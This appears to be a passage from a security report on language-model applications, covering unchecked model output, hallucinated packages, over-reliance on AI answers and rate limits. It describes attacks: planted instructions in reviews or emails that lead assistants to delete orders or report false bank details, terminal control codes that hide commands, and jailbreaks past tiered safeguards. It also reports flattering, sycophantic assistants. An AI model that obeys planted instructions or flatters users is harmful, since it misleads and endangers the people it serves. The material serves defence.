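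A monthly spending cap limits the operator's bill, but on its own it lets an attacker cause an outage. If the cap is $6,000, the attacker can use it up on the first day and leave everyone else without the service for the rest of the month. Per-user caps make this harder, though an attacker with hundreds of fake accounts can still do it. The operator can also reserve part of the budget for established customers.

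Spending caps can fail if the software adds up costs only after each request finishes. If the operator has $1 left under the cap and 1,000 requests costing $0.60 each start at once, all of them may pass the check and cost $600 in total. The software can avoid this by setting aside each request's highest possible cost before it starts, then releasing any unused amount.

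## Outputs passed to other software without checks

Model output that is harmless on a screen can do damage when another program acts on it. If a chatbot displays a command that deletes a folder, nothing happens until the reader runs it, but an application that sends the command straight to the computer's command interpreter deletes the folder at once. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers applications that pass a model's output to other software without enough checking. Anyone who can influence the model's input can influence its output, so OWASP compares the practice to giving users indirect access to extra functions.

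An application should treat a model's output as untrusted, like text typed by a stranger. This prevents errors even when nobody is attacking. For example, a model that correctly copies the surname O'Brien into a database command can break the command, because the apostrophe marks the end of a piece of text.

| Program that receives the text | What it acts on | Possible result | Safer handling |
|---|---|---|---|
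| Web browser | Script tags | Code runs in the user's session and reads private data on the page | Encode the tags so that the browser displays them as text |
| Command interpreter (shell) | A semicolon, which starts a second command | The second command deletes files | Start one fixed program and pass it the values separately |
| File system | Two dots and a slash, which mean "one folder up" | The application opens a file outside the intended folder | Work out the full path, then check it |
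| Terminal window | Invisible control codes | Part of the text disappears from view | Remove the control codes |

The check has to suit the program that receives the text. No single filter can make text safe for all four, since a semicolon that separates commands in a shell is ordinary punctuation on a web page. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises developers to encode output according to where it will appear, and never to run it automatically in a shell.

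Terminals act on control codes in the text they display, a risk that is easy to overlook. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* describes test prompts that get a model to output codes that move the cursor, clear the screen or hide part of an answer. A developer could then approve a command without seeing all of it.

### From a question to a database query

A customer might ask a shop's AI assistant, "How many of my March orders haven't arrived?" The model writes a query in SQL, the language most databases use, and the application runs it.

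In the riskiest design, the application uses a database account with full rights. If an instruction planted in a product review gets the model to write a command that deletes every order, the database will run it. The model can also cause harm by mistake, for example by leaving out the condition that limits a query to the current customer.

With a read-only account, the model can't delete anything from the database, but it can still read other customers' orders or write a query so large that it slows the shop down. The operator can restrict the account to the current customer's rows and set a time limit on queries.

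The strictest design doesn't let the model write SQL at all. Developers prepare a list of allowed query forms, such as this one:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = ? AND month = ? AND status = 'not delivered'
```

The model outputs only the name of the form and the month. The application takes the customer's number from the login, so the model can't change it. The application then passes the two values to the database as bound parameters. If the model outputs a deletion command in place of the month, the database treats the command as a value that matches no month.

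| Design | An instruction to delete all orders | A request for someone else's orders | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-rights account | The database deletes them | The customer sees them | Anything in the database |
| Read-only account | The database refuses | The customer sees them | Anything in the database |
| Read-only account, own rows only | The database refuses | The query finds nothing | Anything about this customer |
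| Allowed forms with bound parameters | No form does this | The login fixes the customer number | Only those with a form |

Bound parameters protect the application only when its developers have written the rest of the query. If the model writes the whole query, an attacker can change the command itself, and passing the values separately does not prevent it. The allowed list protects against this, but it suits a customer service desk better than a company's analysts, who need to ask questions nobody has anticipated. A restricted read-only account is more practical for analysts.

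None of these designs ensures that the answer is right. If the model chooses April instead of March, the database returns a correct count for the wrong month.

### Two flaws from 2025

In July 2025, the security company Cymulate disclosed a flaw in Anthropic's Filesystem MCP Server, a program that lets a model use files in folders the user has approved. The server checked whether the requested path began with the path of an approved folder, so if the user had approved "/work/report", it also accepted "/work/report_private/pay.csv". Anthropic corrected the check in version 2025.7.1.

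In December 2025, the developers of LangChain, a widely used library for building applications on language models, fixed a similar confusion between data and instructions. LangChain saves its objects as text and marks them with a special key, but it did not neutralise the same key when it appeared in ordinary data. An attacker who got a model to include the key in certain parts of its response could make LangChain load that part as one of its own objects. In some set-ups, this could reveal passwords stored on the server. The fix neutralises the key in ordinary data and stops LangChain from loading such secrets by default.

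Both fixes are ordinary software repairs that required no change to a model. The same is true of blocking the image links that carried data out of Copilot in EchoLeak.

### Libraries that do not exist

Programmers build most software from packages, ready-made libraries that they download from public registries. The main registry is PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can upload a package, and installing one can run its code immediately.

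Coding models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can ask models many programming questions, collect the invented names and upload malware under them. When a developer later asks a similar question, the model may recommend one of those names, and a developer who installs the package gets the malware. Root.cz's *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with naming this "slopsquatting" in April 2025.

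*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in 2025, measured how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. The study used 576,000 code samples that 16 models generated in response to questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and prompts based on descriptions of popular packages. Of the 2.23 million package recommendations in these samples, 440,445 (19.7%) were for nonexistent packages. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

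The attack depends on a model repeating its mistakes. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker can find the names a model tends to repeat by asking the same questions several times.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, depending on the model, a range that includes DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model tested. All five models invented the same 104 names, among others, so a malicious package registered under one of those names could reach users of several companies' products.

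These rates look similar to those of the commercial models from 2024, but the two studies counted differently. Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked each model to list the packages its code needed, and only 7% of outputs contained an installation command. Churilov extracted names from installation commands and from the lines of code that load a library. A library's name in code may differ from its name in the registry. In earlier versions of the study, Churilov counted many correct lines as errors for this reason, and correcting this was the main reason the rates fell by about a fifth.

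Smaller models still invent packages much more often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Retrieving information about real packages and giving it to the models cut this to 11.5%, but one method that changes how a model chooses its next token raised it to 32.3%.

### From invented names to attacks

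Experiments show that developers and agents try to install packages that models have invented. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes how the security researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package in 2024 under a name that models kept inventing. It had 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems also download new packages, so the figure doesn't count only people who were fooled.

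A second case shows that an invented name can spread without an attacker. In January 2026, a researcher at the security company Aikido registered the package name "react-codeshift", which a model had apparently made by combining two real names, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The name was in AI-written instructions for coding agents, which developers had copied into 237 code projects, according to Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026). Downloads continued after the researcher registered the name.

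Agents make the attack faster because they can install a package before any person has read its name. *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (The News International, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers registered an unclaimed package name that appeared in a website's documentation for AI agents. Within an hour, a large company's coding agent had contacted their server. The name came from the documentation rather than a model's error, but the agent failed to check it in the same way. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers registered names that popular assistants invent and got their own code to run.

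Evidence of criminal use is weaker. Root.cz describes PhantomRaven, a malware campaign from October 2025, as one of the first large ones in which researchers recognised this pattern of names. A matching name suggests that the attackers intended slopsquatting, but it doesn't show that a model led any victim to the package.

Churilov also checked whether anyone had registered the names that the five models invented. About six months later, 25 of the 2,282 names (1.1%) had been registered, at least one of them for a package containing malware. He didn't inspect the contents of 22 of the 25 packages. A list of the 104 shared names was accidentally public during this time, but only one of them was registered. The comparison was too small to detect an effect of publication unless it was large.

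Invented names appeared in 2.2% to 3.4% of answers. If the registered ones come up as often as the rest, about three answers in 10,000 would recommend a registered name, and many of those packages may be harmless. The risk for a single question is low, but a company's coding agents may ask thousands of questions a week. Models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

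One defence is to look up each package name in the registry. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a system that checks names as the model writes them. But Spracklen and colleagues point out that a lookup fails once an attacker has registered the name, because the package then exists. A list of approved packages protects a company better, with a person checking the publisher and history of any new one. This slows developers down most when they need an unusual library.

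### Security flaws in code that models write

Generated code can be unsafe even when the packages it uses are genuine. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Hammond Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot 89 tasks chosen because a programmer could easily make a dangerous mistake in them. Copilot produced code with well-known security weaknesses 40% of the time. The rate for everyday code would probably be lower. Nobody gave the same tasks to human programmers, so the result doesn't show that Copilot was worse than they were.

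The security company Veracode ran a larger test in 2025, with more than 100 models and 80 tasks, and found a security flaw in 45% of the code samples. It reported that newer and larger models wrote working code more often but were no better at avoiding security flaws. These tasks also had a known insecure solution, and Veracode did not compare the models with human programmers either.

Studies that do compare the two disagree about the size of the difference:

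| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Lost at C* (Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues, 2022) | 58 students writing a program in C, with or without an AI assistant | Serious security bugs at most about 10% more frequent with the assistant |
| *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Neil Perry and colleagues, 2022) | 47 people doing security-related tasks, with or without an assistant | Less secure code with the assistant |
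| CodeRabbit, December 2025 | 470 changes to open-source projects, 320 of them written with AI | About 1.6 times as many security problems per change with AI |

The first two studies were controlled experiments, but they used early OpenAI models. CodeRabbit's comparison is more recent and uses real projects, but developers chose when to use AI, so the AI-written changes may have been longer or harder. CodeRabbit also found the problems using a code review tool that it sells. These studies suggest that AI-assisted code had somewhat more security flaws through 2025, but they can't establish the difference for 2026 models.

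The number of flaws also depends on how much code people produce. If a team with an AI assistant makes twice as many changes, each with 1.6 times as many security problems, it has 3.2 times as many problems to find. Reviewers would have to work much faster or let more problems through.

### Why OWASP ranks the risk last

Improper output handling was second in OWASP's first list, fifth in the 2025 edition and tenth in 2026. Invicti interprets the latest fall as other risks becoming more urgent, not this one shrinking. This is possible because an entry can drop five places while the harm it causes stays the same. OWASP also widened the entry in 2026 to include terminals, programming tools and software that automatically fetches links in a model's answer.

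The incident records probably undercount this risk. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, in which *CWE-1426* covers failure to check the output of generative AI. MITRE discourages analysts from filing real vulnerabilities under this entry and asks them to look for an older weakness that is the root cause. An analyst following this advice would record a flaw in the shop's assistant as SQL injection, perhaps without mentioning the model. An attack that began with a planted instruction might count as prompt injection instead.

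The low rank is more plausibly due to well-known remedies than to low harm. Web developers have used encoding and bound parameters for decades, and the ranking depends mainly on practitioners' votes. Practitioners may reasonably worry less about a flaw they know how to fix, even if it would let an attacker empty a database. Researchers could test the two explanations by checking how many recorded cases of SQL and command injection involved text from a model, and how much damage each one did.

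## Over-reliance: people who accept wrong outputs

Some software acts on a model's output without checking it, and people can make the same mistake. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output that the person could have checked or rejected. In the best-known case, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research in 2023 and filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that did not exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, records that when the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

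### Why models guess

AI researchers call a confident, plausible falsehood a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Models give wrong answers partly because of pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. Grammar and the names of capital cities appear often in the training data, so the model learns them well. A private person's birthday may appear only once, and other people's birthdays don't help predict it. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the data contains no errors.

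Their proof treats the model as a classifier that labels a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Let err be the share of the model's own statements that are false, and let err_c be the classifier's error rate on an equal mix of true and false statements. Then

err ≥ 2 · err_c − |V|/|E| − δ.

|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements the model could make. Their ratio is tiny for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training data, and it is usually small after pretraining. If the classifier mislabels 10% of statements about birthdays, then nearly 20% of the model's own statements about them will be false.

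The proof doesn't mean that a finished assistant has to make such errors, because developers can train it to answer "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) makes this point for a general audience. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of the way developers test them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On these benchmarks, a model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining.

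They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a chance p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model with a 60% chance of being right would then lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one with an 80% chance would gain 0.2.

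OpenAI's results for two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much a penalty can matter. The last three rows are in points per 100 questions.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

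o4-mini scores slightly higher under ordinary grading, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. The comparison is a little unfair to both models because their instructions did not mention a penalty.

The team's later article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests what happens when the question states the penalty. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero with a penalty of 3, so they would have scored higher by never answering. The team also tried a simple fix, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the fix cut errors but lowered accuracy, which would hurt a model's ranking. The fix improved every model's score when the question stated the penalty.

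The experiment shows that a different grading scheme would reward caution, but not how much of the guessing comes from benchmarks. Developers may also favour confident models because customers may not like an assistant that often answers "I don't know".

### How often current models are wrong

The error rate of late-2026 models depends heavily on the questions, so no single figure describes it. Live in the Future, a technology blog, relays results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, on a difficult knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, a record at the time. On the rest, it gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten instead of abstaining. It was therefore wrong on more than a third of all questions, and with a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer it would have scored far below zero.

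This result shows that a model can set a record for knowledge and still rarely answer "I don't know" when that would be correct. It is not an estimate of how often a chatbot misleads its users today, because OpenAI has since released stronger models and most people ask easier questions.

Letting a model look things up reduces errors but doesn't remove them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools are now old, but they were products sold to lawyers for this work.

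### Over-reliance and under-reliance as rates

Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting an output that is right. Researchers can measure both as rates:

over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

Take 100 yes-or-no decisions in which the model is right 90 times, and a person who sees its answer before deciding:

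| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (90 cases) | 85 correct decisions | 5 wrong decisions |
| Model wrong (10 cases) | 8 wrong decisions | 2 correct decisions |

The over-reliance rate is 80%, and the under-reliance rate is 5.6%. The person decides 87 cases correctly, three fewer than the model alone. Someone who accepted every output would have an over-reliance rate of 100% and still get 90 right. To improve on the model, a person has to correct more errors than they introduce. Someone who caught six of the ten wrong answers and still rejected five right ones would get 91 right.

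Average accuracy can hide over-reliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that people do about equally well on average with language models and with web search, but that people who read ChatGPT's explanations did worse on the questions it got wrong.

Accepting a wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model caused the mistake, because the person might have made it unaided. Some researchers therefore record people's answers before showing them the model's. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) instead put plausible false information into a model's replies and measured how much of it reached participants' finished work.

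### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias takes two forms. A doctor may prescribe the wrong drug because the software recommended it, or overlook a tumour because the software didn't mark it. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested the first form in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. These doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, even though all 44 had taken a course on using AI.

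The study was small, and doctors rarely use a tool that is wrong half the time. The effect in a hospital could be smaller because errors are rarer. But each error could also be harder to catch, since people who see hundreds of good suggestions tend to stop looking for bad ones.

On reasoning questions, wrong suggestions may leave people's accuracy about the same. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compares people who saw a model's two most likely answers with people who had no help. On 46 questions that the model got right, seeing its answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points. On 76 questions that it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been chance. People shown a wrong answer adopted it more often than not, but many of them would presumably have got those questions wrong anyway.

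The study also tested a safer arrangement in which the model helped only with parts of a question and people never saw its answer to the whole question. This avoided the gap between the two kinds of question. But on the questions the model got right, these people scored 25.1 points lower than those who saw its answers, which would put them below people who had no help.

For the public, the problem may be under-reliance or poor communication. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked.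 The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of the conversations, which means many people saw a correct suggestion and didn't use it. Others left out symptoms the model needed.

A warning to trust chatbots less would not have helped many of these participants. A hospital that gives doctors a diagnostic tool has a different problem from a company that offers health advice to the public. Each should measure both rates before choosing a remedy.

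### Loss of skill

Catching a model's mistakes takes skill, and using the model may weaken that skill. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

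This was not a randomised trial, so patients may have differed between the two periods, and the doctors may have been busier. A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter, but it needs confirmation from a trial that controls who uses the AI.

Randomised experiments exist for people who are still learning:

| Experiment | With AI | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 1,000 school students in Turkey, ordinary chatbot | 48% better at practice problems | 17% worse than students who never had it |
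| The same school, chatbot that gave hints | 127% better at practice problems | No clear difference |
| 52 programmers learning a new code library | About as fast as without AI | 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% |

The first two rows come from *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025) by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, and the third from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin. These results are mostly about skills people failed to learn rather than skills they lost. The result for the hint-giving chatbot suggests that the harm depends on the design, because students using it still had to work out the answer themselves.

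Lord Sales, a British judge, has warned that people losing the ability to spot errors is a greater long-term danger than the errors themselves, according to TRT Haber's *İngiltere'de yargıya yapay zeka uyarısı*. The Polish study is some of the only direct evidence for this in experienced professionals.

### Invented cases in court

Court filings are the best-documented example of over-reliance outside the laboratory, because opposing lawyers look for mistakes and judges write down what they find. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 decisions about filings with hallucinated material by 23 November 2026. Eleven months earlier, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the number at about 712.

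The number of new filings like these now seems to be falling, although the recent counts may still rise. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and he attributes the decline largely to better models. But the database has grown by about 1,620 entries since late December, and only 1,390 of them fall in these four quarters. The rest are presumably older cases that he found later, and he may find more from the recent quarters in the same way.

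The database can't show how often lawyers rely on invented cases, because it includes only filings that a court noticed and discussed. The legal data company Vaquill points out that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged. Charlotin thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered. In October, Vaquill counted 1,492 entries from the United States, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Lawyers have the means and a professional duty to check citations, while people representing themselves may have no easy way to do so.

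People can check a document repeatedly and still miss its errors. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in which 14 of the 60 decisions cited in a brief did not exist. The lawyer put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never looked up the citations himself. He then filed two more documents with invented cases. The judge ended the case by ruling against his client, and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 in fees and costs.

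Judges and lawyers have also relied on wrong AI outputs. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge in Mississippi whose order cited a nonexistent decision and attributed statements to fictitious people after a law clerk used an AI tool. An appeals court gave the case to another judge in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that journalists found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a $21 million dispute, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented.

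### Wrong answers about the news

People who get their news from an AI assistant have no opponent checking the answers. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. They found serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31%, and major inaccuracies, including outdated information, in 20%.

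The 45% figure includes true answers with poor sources, so it is not an error rate in the usual sense. The assistants also date from mid-2025. The study measured what the assistants wrote, not what readers believed, but a BBC survey published with it found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, trust AI to summarise information accurately.

### What makes a wrong answer convincing

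Listeners take hesitation or vagueness as a sign that a speaker may be wrong. A language model's fluency gives readers no such sign. Kalai and colleagues' analysis implies that pretraining teaches a model grammar and tone far more reliably than facts that appear only once in the training data, so the model writes an invented birthday as fluently as anything else.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to read models' explanations and estimate the chance that the answers were right. Participants were more confident after longer explanations, even though the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. They also overestimated the models' accuracy in general. Their estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal probabilities.

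People also trust a model more when it agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on 1,604 people who asked for advice about personal conflicts. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right, rated the answers as better and trusted the model more. There was usually no single correct answer, so the experiments don't measure over-reliance directly. But when a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief, the user loses a likely reason to check it.

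### Remedies

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies into those that get people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that tell them more about how reliable the model is.

A warning is the easiest remedy in the second group to add. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Jessica Bo and colleagues tested a warning, highlighting of uncertain passages, and a version that gave the reasoning but left the user to work out the answer. The 400 participants answered law-school reasoning questions or estimated quantities in pictures, saw a model's advice and then answered again. The remedies reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad. A general warning makes people more suspicious of all advice, so they reject some that is right as well as some that is wrong.

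A message about the particular answer can be more useful than a general warning. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that people accept fewer wrong answers when the answers begin with words such as "I'm not sure, but", though the effect depends on the phrasing. This works only if the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong, because a hedge on every answer would be just another general warning.

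*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. But in a 2023 study using mazes, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer much easier to check than to work out alone. A link to the right paragraph of a document does this, but a page of plausible reasoning may take longer to check than the answer itself.

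A company can also ask people to decide before they see the model's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), this and similar measures reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. But people liked the most effective measures least, so a company may be reluctant to add them. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people who were prompted with questions about the assumptions in a model's writing plan missed fewer of its errors than people who were prompted with what-if questions. The difference was small, and no other pair of groups differed significantly.

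Where an independent record exists, checking against it is better than any of these. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes free tools for doing so. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* relays an analysis of 3,609 errors in legal filings, which gives an idea of how far automatic checks can go:

| Error | Share | How to find it |
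|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 53% | Look up the citation |
| The case exists but the filing misdescribes it | 26% | Read the decision |
| The quotation is false | 20% | Search the decision for the words |

Software can do the first and third checks reliably, which would cover nearly three-quarters of these errors. The second requires a person who understands the law. If lawyers widely adopt such software, misdescribed cases are likely to make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

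### When trusting the model is reasonable

Some people accept wrong answers because checking costs more than it is worth. Let q be the chance that an answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the cost of a check that always finds the error. Checking pays only if

q · L > c.

If a model is wrong 10% of the time and checking an answer takes £5 worth of someone's time, checking is worthwhile only when a wrong answer could cost them more than £50. Someone choosing a film can reasonably skip the check. Experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues support the idea that people make this sort of calculation, since participants relied less on wrong advice when checking was easier or when they stood to gain more from a right answer.

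This is a good defence of much everyday reliance, and it shows that a high over-reliance rate isn't always a fault. But it works only if people know q, and they usually don't. A model's error rate may be 1% for capital cities and 90% for obscure facts, with the same tone for both. The formula also leaves out who bears the loss. The lawyer in the trademark case saved himself perhaps two hours by not looking up 60 citations, and his client lost the case. His own bill of nearly $39,000 was enough by itself to justify checking them.

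A third problem is that people judge a model's reliability from experience with easy questions. Someone who has used a model for months to reword emails has seen few serious errors, but that is weak evidence of its reliability on drug doses. An employer can decide in advance which kinds of output someone must check, based on the possible loss from an error rather than on how well the model has done so far.

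### Whether a security threat needs an attacker

Unlike the NIST taxonomy, OWASP's Top 10 covers false outputs even when no attacker is involved. Infosecurity Magazine lists security incidents, financial loss and disrupted operations among the possible consequences. But mistakes and attacks are still worth separating, because a security team that treats every factual mistake as a security incident will have little time left for attacks.

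A company that ignores over-reliance will underestimate the damage an attacker can do. A planted instruction that changes the time of a meeting, or malware registered under a package name that models hallucinate, works only if someone accepts the model's output. The person reading that output usually can't tell whether an error came from an attacker or from the model itself.

An attacker also makes it unreasonable to rely on an assistant's average accuracy. If errors are accidental, a finance clerk may be right to accept an assistant's summaries of supplier emails when one in 1,000 contains a mistake and most mistakes are trivial. But an attacker would target the largest invoice and make the assistant report false bank details for it, so the probability of error (q) is close to 1 where the loss (L) is highest. The clerk should therefore confirm changed bank details by calling a known number,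 however accurate the summaries have been.

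## Access limits, rate limits and monitoring

A provider or operator can make many kinds of attack harder at once by limiting who may use a model and how often, and by keeping records of what users do. These controls don't require anyone to recognise a particular attack, so they can help against new ones. They do little against an attacker who needs only one try or who prepares the attack elsewhere.

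### What a rate limit slows down

A rate limit caps how many requests a user can send in a given time. In an example from OWASP, an attack needs 10,000 queries and the limit is one a minute, so the attack takes about 167 hours, or seven days. That gives the operator time to notice it and close the account. More generally, an attack that needs N queries takes

T = N / (k · r) minutes,

where k is the number of accounts the attacker controls and r is the number of queries each account may send per minute.

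A limit of one query a minute would be too slow for many honest users. An agent that makes 200 requests per task would need more than three hours to finish one. A limit of 60 a minute would let the agent finish in under four minutes, but it would also let the attacker finish in less than three hours.

A common compromise is to give each account an allowance that refills slowly. If the allowance holds B queries and refills at r per minute, an account can send at most B + r·t queries in t minutes. With B = 200 and r = 1, the agent can do its task without waiting, while the attacker still needs almost a week. The limit inconveniences only users whose agents do more than about seven such tasks a day.

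OWASP's rough estimates show which attacks a rate limit can delay. The last column assumes a single account limited to one query a minute.

| Attack | Queries sent to the target | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion or model inversion, with no knowledge of the model | Thousands | About 17 hours per 1,000 queries |
| Evasion or model inversion, with full knowledge | About a tenth as many | Hours |
| Adversarial patch | Tens | Under two hours |
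| Prompt injection, or extraction of training data | Dozens to hundreds, but sometimes one ready-made input | A minute to several hours |
| Membership inference | One or more, depending on how many people the attacker tests | From a minute |
| Copying a model's behaviour | More for a model that accepts more varied inputs | Up to many years |
| Any attack prepared on a similar model | None until the finished input | None |

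These numbers are only a starting point for an operator's own tests, and some services can't use strict limits. OWASP mentions emergency dispatch, medical triage and real-time fraud detection, where a delayed answer could do more damage than an attack.

### Attacks that escape the limit

A rate limit does not stop an attack that works the first time. Someone who plants an instruction in an email that a company's assistant reads may never query the assistant themselves, because an employee's ordinary question triggers the attack. An attacker who develops an altered image on an open-weight model sends the real target only one request.

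Attackers can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. At one query a minute, that many exchanges would take 30 years from a single account but only 11 hours from 24,000. A cap on the combined queries of all users would still slow attackers down, but it would also delay honest customers.

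### Identity checks

Checking who opens an account makes extra accounts more expensive. If each account is limited to one query a minute, an attacker needs 167 accounts to send 10,000 queries in an hour. If an account requires only an email address and costs 10 cents, the total is about $17. If it requires a verified identity that costs $20 to fake or buy, the total is about $3,300. That would deter a casual attacker but not a company that wants to copy a model worth millions.

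Accounts also let an operator trace requests to a person or company, which makes rate limits and investigations more useful. But criminals can steal a customer's login, and an approved user can be dishonest. OWASP points out that authentication confirms who a user is but not what they intend. An agent that follows a planted instruction still has valid credentials, so it passes every identity check.

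### One model, several sets of safeguards

Since 2026, developers have also used identity checks to decide which safeguards a customer gets. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same parameters, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos 5.1 for people and organisations it has vetted. The newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are also a single model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

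Like Fable 5, Fable 5.1 usually routes flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore expects it to be about as capable as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, however capable the underlying model is. A jailbreak that gets past the filters removes this limit because it reaches the stronger underlying model.

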